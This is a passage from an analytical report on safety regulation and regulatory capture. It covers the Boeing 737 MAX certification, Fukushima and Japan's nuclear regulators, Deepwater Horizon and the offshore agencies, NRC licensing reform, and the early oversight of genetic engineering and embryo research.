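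The officials had some reason to think a short delay was safe. The 15 crashes, if spread evenly over 30 years, would mean one every two years, or roughly a one-in-four chance of another in six months. The early risk would be lower than that, because Boeing had delivered only a small part of the planned fleet. Still, these are very high odds by the standards of airline safety. The estimate also depended on assumptions about how often pilots would react in time, which the first crash had given the FAA good reason to doubt.

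On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX soon after it left Addis Ababa. The plane crashed within six minutes of take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

### Too few experts, pressure from managers, or hidden information

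The FAA was short of experts. An international review that the agency commissioned found that only six of its 24 engineers overseeing Boeing were senior, and that each Boeing aircraft programme had two technical staff. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, the unions representing its engineers and inspectors warned that the agency planned to reduce engineers' role in overseeing certification even further. The shortage helps explain why the FAA delegated so much, but not why people who knew about the problems with MCAS kept them from the agency.

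There is also good evidence of pressure from managers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the FAA's representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. This evidence is valuable because Boeing collected it before either crash. Inside the FAA, managers overruled their own specialists on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft, the 787. In a 2020 survey, 56 per cent of the FAA's certification staff thought outside influence was affecting safety, although the crashes may have influenced their answers. But the House committee does not describe any case of a manager overruling an FAA engineer's objection to MCAS.

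In January 2021, to settle a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots the following year, so it is less certain who was personally to blame. The FAA also failed to share information internally. The inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the more powerful version of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements had not.

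The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The process included too little guidance on adding new technology to old aircraft, so a more honest company could have complied with it and still left the FAA with a poor understanding of the software.

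Hidden information is the best explanation for the FAA's failure to catch the problems with MCAS, but pressure and understaffing made it much easier to hide. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm has to find a costly, covert way to reward an official for keeping quiet. But Boeing already paid the FAA's representatives and could affect their careers, so they had a reason to stay quiet even if nobody asked them to. More FAA engineers might have asked better questions, but they would still have needed access to the test results.

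### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system might fail. The FAA must examine a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. It also approves each company employee who will act on its behalf, and the law penalises managers who interfere with these employees.

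If these changes had been in force, they would have addressed most of what went wrong with MCAS. Boeing would have had to disclose the software's failure modes, and the FAA would have had a clear reason to ask about reaction times. But enforcing the law is harder, as another provision shows. It barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022, but Congress exempted two versions of the MAX that were still awaiting certification, on condition that Boeing add other safety features.

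The inspector general doubted whether the FAA's own reforms had gone far enough, finding that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, and the seats beside the hole happened to be empty. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to reach damaged rivets but had not recorded it, so nobody checked that the bolts had been put back. The NTSB blamed Boeing's poor training and supervision of its workers, and said the FAA's ineffective oversight had contributed.

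This was a fault in one aircraft's assembly, whereas MCAS was a fault in the design of the whole fleet. Since November 2019, FAA inspectors, rather than Boeing, had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, which confirms that the finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. But this final check did not protect against a mistake that workers had already hidden behind the cabin wall.

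### Boeing gets some of its powers back

In 2022, the FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 787 because of production defects. View from the Wing reports that officials tried to restore Boeing's authority in August 2023. The inspector general later found that the officials had used no objective criteria, that problems on the 737 line were getting worse, and that the case for the 787 was based on only three inspections. The Alaska Airlines accident stopped the plan.

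The FAA handled its next attempt more carefully. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for the two models in alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) announced that its findings about production quality were comparable to Boeing's, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue all the certificates again. In May 2025, it had renewed Boeing's wider delegated authority for three years. Boeing still cannot approve a new version of the MAX by itself.

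Alternating weeks was a sensible way to compare the FAA's inspectors with Boeing's, since both groups checked aircraft from the same factories over the same period. If Boeing's representatives had been much more lenient, a gap should have appeared. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing them, and its staff may be less careful now that the comparison has ended. The trial also could not reveal defects that both groups missed, and the announcement includes no figures for what either group found. The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production, where they would have had to look to catch the missing bolts.

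### Why flying became so much safer

Over the 20 years to 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95 per cent, according to FAA figures that the House committee cites. From 2010 to 2018, one passenger died in an accident on an American airline. The committee thinks this record made Boeing and the FAA complacent. The long run without a major crash ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

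Safety has improved worldwide too. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The later period includes both MAX crashes. Better engines, flight simulators and collision warnings account for much of the improvement, and nobody has fully separated their effects from those of good institutions. But engineers can only fix dangers that somebody has noticed, and the United States has two institutions that are unusually good at finding them.

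Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's agencies freely. Its five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. After an accident, its staff collect the wreckage and flight recorders, and manufacturers, airlines and unions lend specialists to help. The board then publishes a probable cause and recommends changes. People suing for damages cannot use its conclusions as evidence in court, which makes it easier for everyone involved to cooperate.

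The NTSB cannot write rules or fine anyone. This weakens the board, but it also has no earlier approval to defend. When it investigated a battery fire on a 787 in 2013, it found that Boeing's safety assessment had missed the most severe effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had failed to notice. This finding was a clear warning about delegation more than two years before the FAA certified the MAX. The FAA must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. The board's independence also depends on presidents not interfering with its members, and in May 2025 the White House dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown.

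The other institution, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, collects reports of mistakes and near misses before anyone is hurt. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

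The FAA set up a safety reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what happened. Analysts may call for more details before removing everything that could identify the person. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports and sends out alerts about the hazards it finds.

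The reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. They also prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them. After the Lion Air crash, American pilots used the system to complain that the MAX's manual was inadequate, but the aircraft kept flying. The system is designed mainly for people who operate and maintain aircraft, so a Boeing engineer was unlikely to use it to report a worrying simulator test. The 2020 law required a confidential reporting scheme for the FAA's own engineers and inspectors, but the people who knew most about MCAS worked for Boeing.

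## Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon, where regulators also promoted the industry

Until 1996 the FAA had a legal duty to promote air travel as well as keep it safe. Congress removed the duty to promote after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida that year, killing 110 people. An agency has a dual mandate if it must keep an industry safe while also promoting it or earning revenue from it. Governments often give agencies dual mandates when a technology is new, because the few officials who understand it are usually the ones trying to develop it.

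When an agency must both promote an industry and keep it safe, promotion has the advantage because its results are easier to measure. The agency can report how much oil or electricity the industry produced last year, but nobody can count the accidents that safety rules prevented. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for an easily measured task draw effort away from one that is hard to measure. Official inquiries found a similar problem behind the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of April 2010 and the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011.

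### Japan's nuclear regulator and its parent ministry

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, Japan built reactors to depend less on imported fuel. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) promoted nuclear power, and from 2001 it also contained the main safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA).

NISA's career officials usually changed jobs every two or three years, as is normal in Japanese ministries. An official who had just learned how a plant's cooling system worked might move to a post unrelated to reactors, or to one promoting them. Rotation gives officials less time to form corrupt friendships, but it also left NISA relying on the power companies' engineers, who could spend whole careers on reactors.

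Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a commission of ten outsiders to investigate the accident, and they heard from 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) found that NISA regularly asked the companies what they wanted before it introduced a rule. In one case it told them they need not plan for a complete loss of power, because this was unlikely, and then asked them to write the report justifying that decision. NISA ignored several requests for evidence of this until the commission used its legal powers.

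A later review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, which a Japanese think tank organised, contrasts two styles of regulation. In the "homework style", the regulator sets tasks and treats a plant as safe once the operator has completed them. An objective-driven regulator sets an aim, such as protecting residents in an accident, and lets the operator decide how to achieve it. Either style could have dealt with tsunamis, but NISA never required plants to protect their reactors from them.

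### The tsunami warnings

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed its Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s to withstand a tsunami of about 3 metres. In 2002 it raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The Diet commission found that power companies had been improperly involved in choosing this method and that NISA had accepted it without checking it.

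Also in 2002, a government research body estimated a 20 per cent chance of a large tsunami-producing earthquake within 30 years somewhere along the trench off Japan's east coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used this work to calculate that waves could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where reactors 1 to 4 stood about 10 metres above the sea. Senior managers doubted the estimate and asked the civil engineers' society to study it further. TEPCO gave NISA the figure on 7 March 2011.

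NISA had other warnings. According to the Diet commission, NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. In 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist on one of NISA's advisory panels, asked why TEPCO had not considered the huge tsunami that struck the region in 869. NISA still accepted TEPCO's interim safety review, which covered new earthquake standards. TEPCO was supposed to finish the review by June 2009 but privately postponed the deadline to January 2016. By March 2011 it had added none of the necessary reinforcements to reactors 1 to 3, and NISA had not made it add them.

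On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The reactors shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so pumps must keep cooling it. The earthquake also caused a tsunami, which flooded the site to about 14 metres and destroyed most of the emergency generators and the pumps that drew in seawater. Without enough cooling, three reactor cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

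Backup equipment is valuable only if the same event cannot disable all of it. Suppose two generators each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If both are in a basement that a flood would fill, the chance of losing both is at least the chance of a flood. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled equipment that engineers had counted as separate layers of protection.

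Some of this criticism may be hindsight. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. The majority reasoned that the tsunami was much larger than predicted, so a sea wall based on the prediction would probably have failed. One of the four judges dissented, partly because the government could also have required watertight buildings. The dissent is more convincing as a judgement on NISA, because waterproof doors and a generator on higher ground were fairly cheap and would have helped against a wave of almost any height.

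### Whether the industry or the government bent the regulator

The National Diet of Japan's commission called the accident "manmade" and described NISA as a typical case of regulatory capture. The power companies feared that new rules would force them to stop their reactors and help campaigners who were suing to close the plants. In 2010, when regulators began moving towards compulsory measures against severe accidents, the companies' federation lobbied to slow them down. This is stronger evidence of intent than most accusations of capture have, and it comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard.

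But NISA might have been lenient with the companies even without lobbying. It was part of METI, which wanted the reactors to keep running, and officials had assured the public for years that the reactors were safe, so demanding expensive improvements would have been embarrassing. The commission describes TEPCO both as manipulating the regulators and as obeying METI. Limits on lobbying would address only the manipulation. Keeping METI's interests from influencing safety regulation requires moving the regulator out of the ministry.

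The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. This seems too broad, because the Onagawa plant had the same national culture and the same regulator, and it shut down safely despite being closer to the earthquake. That was largely because the company that built it had put it almost 15 metres above the sea. Under NISA, people living near a plant depended mostly on the caution of whichever company owned it.

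### Selling oil leases and inspecting the rigs

The US Minerals Management Service (MMS), created in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the income. It also approved their drilling plans and inspected their rigs. By law it had to encourage the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil while protecting workers and the environment.

In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and had sex and used drugs with employees of the firms they regulated, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil* (2026). About a third of the staff in one programme had taken gifts. These officials sold oil that companies had handed over instead of cash, so their conduct does little to explain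 a drilling accident. A May 2010 report, more relevant to safety, found that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

Most inspectors simply had too much work. The number of producing wells in water deeper than 1,000 feet rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009, while the number of inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico barely changed. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010) compares the Gulf with the agency's small Pacific office.

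| | Gulf of Mexico | Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 55 | 5 |
| Production facilities | More than 3,000 | 23 |
| Facilities per inspector | About 55 | About 5 |
| Inspections without notice, 2009 | Under 3% | 92% |

The Pacific and Gulf offices had the same dual mandate, so the mandate cannot fully explain why the Pacific office was so much more thorough. Its inspectors had time to make unannounced partial inspections of every platform every other month. In the Gulf, security rules often required a day's notice, and some crews stopped work until the inspector left. The government also earned most of its oil revenue in the Gulf, so officials there were probably under more pressure to avoid delaying drilling.

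Permit reviews suffered too. Engineers on call at night approved changes to wells without access to the relevant databases, and one said he wrote down what the company told him and made an educated guess. Since 2005, a fifth of the Gulf's drilling permits had included at least one exception to the rules. The inspector general praised the staff as dedicated and found no evidence that overwork had led to improper approvals, but these conditions made mistakes more likely.

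The agency's review of spill cleanup plans was weak. The Denver Post (2010) found that the agency had approved drilling quickly while playing down the danger of spills, and had accepted a deficient plan from BP. BP's plan for the Gulf listed walruses among the animals to protect, although none live there, and named a scientist who had died years earlier as an expert adviser. BP also claimed to be ready for a spill of 250,000 barrels a day. The actual spill released roughly 60,000 barrels a day at its peak, and BP took almost three months to stop it.

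### What the presidential commission concluded

BP was finishing its Macondo well on 20 April 2010 when oil and gas rushed up the pipe and exploded, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported in January 2011 that BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean had made avoidable mistakes. It listed nine decisions that had increased the risk, at least seven of which saved time. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had approved one of them, the decision to set a cement plug unusually deep in the well.

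The crew had also misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was leaking. No MMS rule required this test or explained how to interpret it, so more frequent inspections alone might not have helped. The commission found that the agency had tried under several administrations to require companies to keep a documented system for managing safety, but industry opposition delayed the rule until September 2010. Companies also helped defeat a proposal to collect more data on accidents, and they had no legal duty to report near misses. Aviation regulators had been collecting such reports for more than 30 years.

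KUNC's *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched* (2011) reports that the commission's co-chairman, Bob Graham, said officials were "consistently outmatched" and lacked expertise. He also said, in ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, that the conflict within the MMS had consistently put revenue ahead of safety. Incompetence was at least as damaging as greed. The commission mentions a drafting mistake in oil leases that was costing the government tens of billions of dollars. An agency skilled at maximising revenue is unlikely to have made that mistake.

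Politicians were also partly responsible. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, connects the agency's history to public and political opinion, which had moved towards more production before the spill. It may be misleading to call officials who approved wells quickly captured if they were doing what elected leaders wanted. The same defence applies to some of the missing safety rules, since the agency gave up its proposal to collect more accident data after the White House's budget office accepted the industry's complaints about the cost.

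The commission recommended a safety agency inside the Interior Department but independent of its leasing officials, led by a technically qualified director with a fixed term of five or six years. It also wanted the oil industry to pay for regulation through fees and to create its own safety institute, as reactor operators had done.

### Japan's new regulator

Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which belongs administratively to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent. The law barred NRA staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, with some exceptions in the first five years. Most of the early staff came from NISA, so the NRA started with much the same expertise. It added several hundred specialists in 2014 by absorbing a technical support organisation.

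The NRA's standards of July 2013 require much stronger protection against earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power, at old reactors as well as new ones. Only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted by the end of 2025, and companies had permanently closed about 20 others. The NRA is only partly responsible for these numbers, because courts have stopped some reactors and companies normally wait for local governments to consent.

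The NRA's individual decisions are better evidence. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from running the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant over security failures, and kept the ban until late 2023. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie beneath it. NISA probably would not have done either. However, the NRA took 12 years to approve a reactor at Tomari, on the northern island of Hokkaido.

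Delay does harm, as it does with medicines. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices after the reactors closed led to at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014, mainly because people heated their homes less in winter. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, though more than 2,000 people died from the effects of the evacuation. The estimate depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of prices from everything else that changed after the disaster, but it is still a good reason not to treat closing reactors as free of risk.

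The separation has already weakened a little. A 2023 law let some reactors run for more than 60 years and gave METI the power to grant extensions, although the NRA still has to approve each reactor's safety. The NRA's commissioners voted four to one for the change. Akira Ishiwatari, who voted against it, said that no new scientific finding justified it and that it would not make reactors safer.

### America divides its offshore agency and rejoins it

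The Obama administration abolished the MMS and by October 2011 had divided its work among three bodies, one to lease the seabed, one to enforce safety and environmental rules, and one to collect the revenue. Graham and his co-chairman, William Reilly, had warned that separation inside the Interior Department would not go far enough while the divisions reported to the same senior official.

The reform removed a conflict of interest but did not supply all the skills that the old agency had lacked. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office reported that the safety bureau had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. There has been no American offshore spill on the same scale since Deepwater Horizon, but such disasters are too rare for this to show that the new structure worked.

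In April 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would combine the leasing and safety bureaus in a new Marine Minerals Administration. Revenue collection would stay separate, according to Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* (2026). In Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*, the offshore industry's trade association argues that two agencies applying the same law can cause inconsistency and delay. The Interior Department promises to keep all existing protections. Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, notes that the department had strengthened the separation only three years earlier, by moving safety oversight of offshore wind to the safety bureau. He adds that a new law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf over the coming decades.

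Leading Democrats asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 8 July 2026). The department completed the merger anyway (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 13 July 2026). In late August its acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton, one of the contractors the commission had blamed for the Macondo blowout (Patteson, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*, 2026). Because one director now oversees both leasing and safety, an official's hopes of working in the oil industry could affect more decisions than before, though Giacona's new job does not prove that he favoured Halliburton.

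The industry's complaint about duplication is reasonable, and a shared office for routine paperwork might have dealt with it. The merger goes much further, because the official who must hold the lease sales on time can now also set the inspectors' priorities.

### The complaint that America's nuclear regulator is too cautious

The United States had separated the promotion and regulation of nuclear power decades before Fukushima. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted and licensed reactors until Congress abolished it in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and another agency took over development. Many supporters of nuclear power think the NRC then became so cautious that it held back construction.

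They point first to how little the country has built. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) cites a claim by the American Action Forum, a think tank, that the NRC approved only two plants under the licensing system it adopted in 1989. That number is misleading, because the NRC issued combined construction and operating licences for 14 reactors at eight sites between 2012 and 2018. Companies finished only two of those reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

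Critics have better evidence on new designs. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for approval, and final certification came about six years after it applied. The NRC also charges companies by the hour to review their applications, so they pay more when reviewers are slow or ask unnecessary questions. Joe Dominguez, who heads Constellation, the largest American operator of nuclear plants, calls regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

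Critics also object to American radiation rules, which they say give operators no clear point at which to stop spending. Regulators assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, with no completely safe level, and require operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Defenders answer that "reasonably" already allows for cost, and that the NRC puts a dollar value on avoided radiation when it compares options.

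The NRC's overall safety goal, adopted in 1986, is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Americans' risk was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit on the added risk was about one in two million a year. But companies also had to satisfy many detailed rules, even if their designs easily met the goal.

Defenders of the NRC argue that economics hurt the nuclear industry more than regulation did. Utilities were already cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as demand for electricity slowed and interest rates rose. Cheap natural gas later made new reactors hard to justify. Vogtle received its licence in 2012 and still finished about seven years late, costing more than $30 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. Incomplete designs, poor construction management and the bankruptcy of the main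 contractor caused much of the delay.

A 2020 study of American nuclear construction costs by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues supports a middle position. They found that the cost of containment buildings, which hold in radioactive material after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers' productivity at recent projects was also far below what the industry had expected. Excessive caution probably matters most to companies with unfamiliar designs, which may run out of money before they can show that their reactors are safe. It is much less convincing as the main reason large conventional plants cost so much.

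### Faster licensing and a less independent commission

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. The act cut fees for advanced reactor applicants and created prizes for new technology. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include licensing efficiently and not unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objected that this would weaken the focus on safety. The new wording doesn't create a dual mandate, because the NRC still has no duty to get reactors built, but it does give officials a reason to consider the harm caused by delay.

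President Trump's executive order of May 2025 went much further. It required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, decide on reactor licences within 18 months and reconsider its approach to low doses of radiation. Reviews have become faster. In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, after about 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. But they had started a year before the order, so the order cannot explain all of the improvement.

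In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, an optional licensing route for new reactor designs. It relies less on detailed instructions and more on companies' calculations of how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that the rule drops the phrase about keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, though the NRC's general radiation standards still apply. The new approach suits unfamiliar reactors much better than rules written for older ones. But a calculation can leave out an important danger, as TEPCO's did, so NRC staff will need enough expertise to notice what is missing.

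Two more rules followed in the autumn. The first lets companies reuse evidence from reactors built under the energy and defence departments, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Opponents worry that some of this evidence will be classified, or that the departments tolerated greater risks. The NRC replied that it would still make its own assessment, and it added wording to confirm that safety standards had not changed. The second rule sets strict deadlines for hearings where outsiders challenge a licence, usually within an 18-month or 12-month schedule. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC dropped a proposal to restrict non-lawyers from representing challengers.

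The NRC must meet the deadlines with a weaker staff. In May 2026, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. The administration's proposed budget would cut almost 200 more jobs. The FDA's experience with deadlines suggests that this is risky.

The threat to the NRC's independence comes from the White House. A February 2025 order required independent agencies to submit regulatory decisions for review before making them final. In May officials said the nuclear orders would not remove any commissioners, but in June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic appointee whose term ran until 2029. The dispute over whether a president can lawfully do this affects many other agencies. A member of Trump's cost-cutting team reportedly said he expected the NRC to "rubberstamp" designs the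 Energy Department had already approved.

In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, Stein argues that the NRC was never wholly independent of the rest of government, and that this need not be a problem as long as it can do its legal job and the industry does not control it. He is right that Congress and the president may set nuclear policy. But the president now wants reactors built quickly and has dismissed a commissioner before his term ended. The remaining commissioners may reasonably fear for their jobs if they refuse a licence, even though the law gives them no duty to promote the industry.

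The NRC is also reducing the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress created in 1957. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee will concentrate on new or noteworthy safety questions and no longer routinely review licence renewals. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but the rule also removes the committee's right to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. NISA's advisers in Japan could have used that right when they raised the danger of a large tsunami. The estimated saving is only about $390,000 a year. The change takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

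## Genetic engineering and embryo research, where rules followed the science

Congress strengthened drug law after thalidomide and aircraft law after two crashes, and Japan replaced its nuclear regulator after a meltdown. Genetic engineering is unusual because the restrictions came before anyone had been hurt, and researchers asked for them. The American government relaxed most of the rules within about six years, as evidence grew that the work was safer than people had feared. Britain has also regulated research on human embryos cautiously since 1990, but its law has been harder to update.

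### Scientists pause their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

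In July 1974 a committee under Berg published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. According to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, the committee also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975. The pause had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers observed it.

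The about 140 people at Asilomar disagreed strongly about the danger, which nobody had measured, but most accepted that work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets. Researchers would also use bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory, for instance because they needed a chemical that is rare in nature to build their cell walls. This biological precaution would still work if somebody made a mistake such as leaving a door open.

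### Guidelines that changed with the evidence

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment.

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice on an open bench |
| P2 | Restricted access and care to avoid creating airborne droplets |
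| P3 | Safety cabinets, and air that flows into the laboratory but not out to the corridor |
| P4 | Sealed cabinets, airlocks, showers on leaving and sterilised waste |

Researchers could trade one kind of protection for another. To copy random pieces of primate DNA, they needed either a P4 laboratory and weakened bacteria, or a P3 laboratory and bacteria that animal tests had confirmed were weakened. The NIH banned six kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release of the new organisms. It also said it would review the guidelines at least once a year, with help from its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee.

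The evidence soon supported relaxing the rules. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes researchers gave it. NIH scientists then ran an experiment close to Berg's original one, in which they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Hardly any of the mice became infected, although tiny amounts of the virus itself infected them easily.

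The NIH lowered the containment levels for many experiments in December 1978 and exempted others. In 1980 it moved most work with the standard strain to the lowest level, and in 1982 it replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review. The advisory committee had less and less to do. It turned to gene therapy, in which doctors put new genes into patients. But the NIH took away the committee's power to approve these trials in 1997 and ended its review of individual trials in 2019. The NIH then renamed the committee and broadened its role to advising on emerging technologies.

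Researchers had an interest in looser rules, but evidence also supported the relaxation. The experiments on mice could have shown a danger, and decades of routine use have not produced the epidemic that people feared. Gene therapy gives less reason for confidence. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The committee had approved the trial while it still had the power to refuse, so keeping that power might not have saved him. Investigators later found that researchers across the field had not promptly reported most serious side effects to the NIH, which made it hard for the committee to learn from them.

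### Who was missing from Asilomar

Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the participants as "an elite group of scientists, policymakers, and journalists". Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. The organisers also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people largely off the agenda, although the public had an obvious interest in both. The NIH now had a dual mandate, because it had to write safety rules for research that it funded and wanted to succeed.

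These are fair criticisms of how the scientists made the decision, but the early guidelines were stricter than they needed to be, whereas critics of self-regulation usually predict lax rules. Scientists had reasons beyond public spirit to be careful. They feared that Congress would impose worse rules, and lawyers at Asilomar had warned them that they could be sued after an accident.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed that the public could have been involved. When Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory in 1976, the city council halted the more hazardous work and appointed a panel of residents, none of them experts in the field. After months of hearings, the panel recommended allowing the research with a few extra precautions. Also in 1976, Britain set up a national advisory group that included trade unionists and representatives of the public.

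The more serious weakness was that the guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding. The NIH could not have done this to a private company. Companies mostly promised to comply. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to make the rules universal but passed none.

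### Britain licenses embryo research

Britain put its rules for human embryos into law. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in 1978. In 1984, a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended letting scientists study embryos under licence, but only for 14 days after fertilisation.

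Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains that an embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the start of the process that forms organs, at about day 14. That is also when the embryo can no longer split into twins. Another day might have been almost as defensible, but Warnock wanted a limit that people could check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14".

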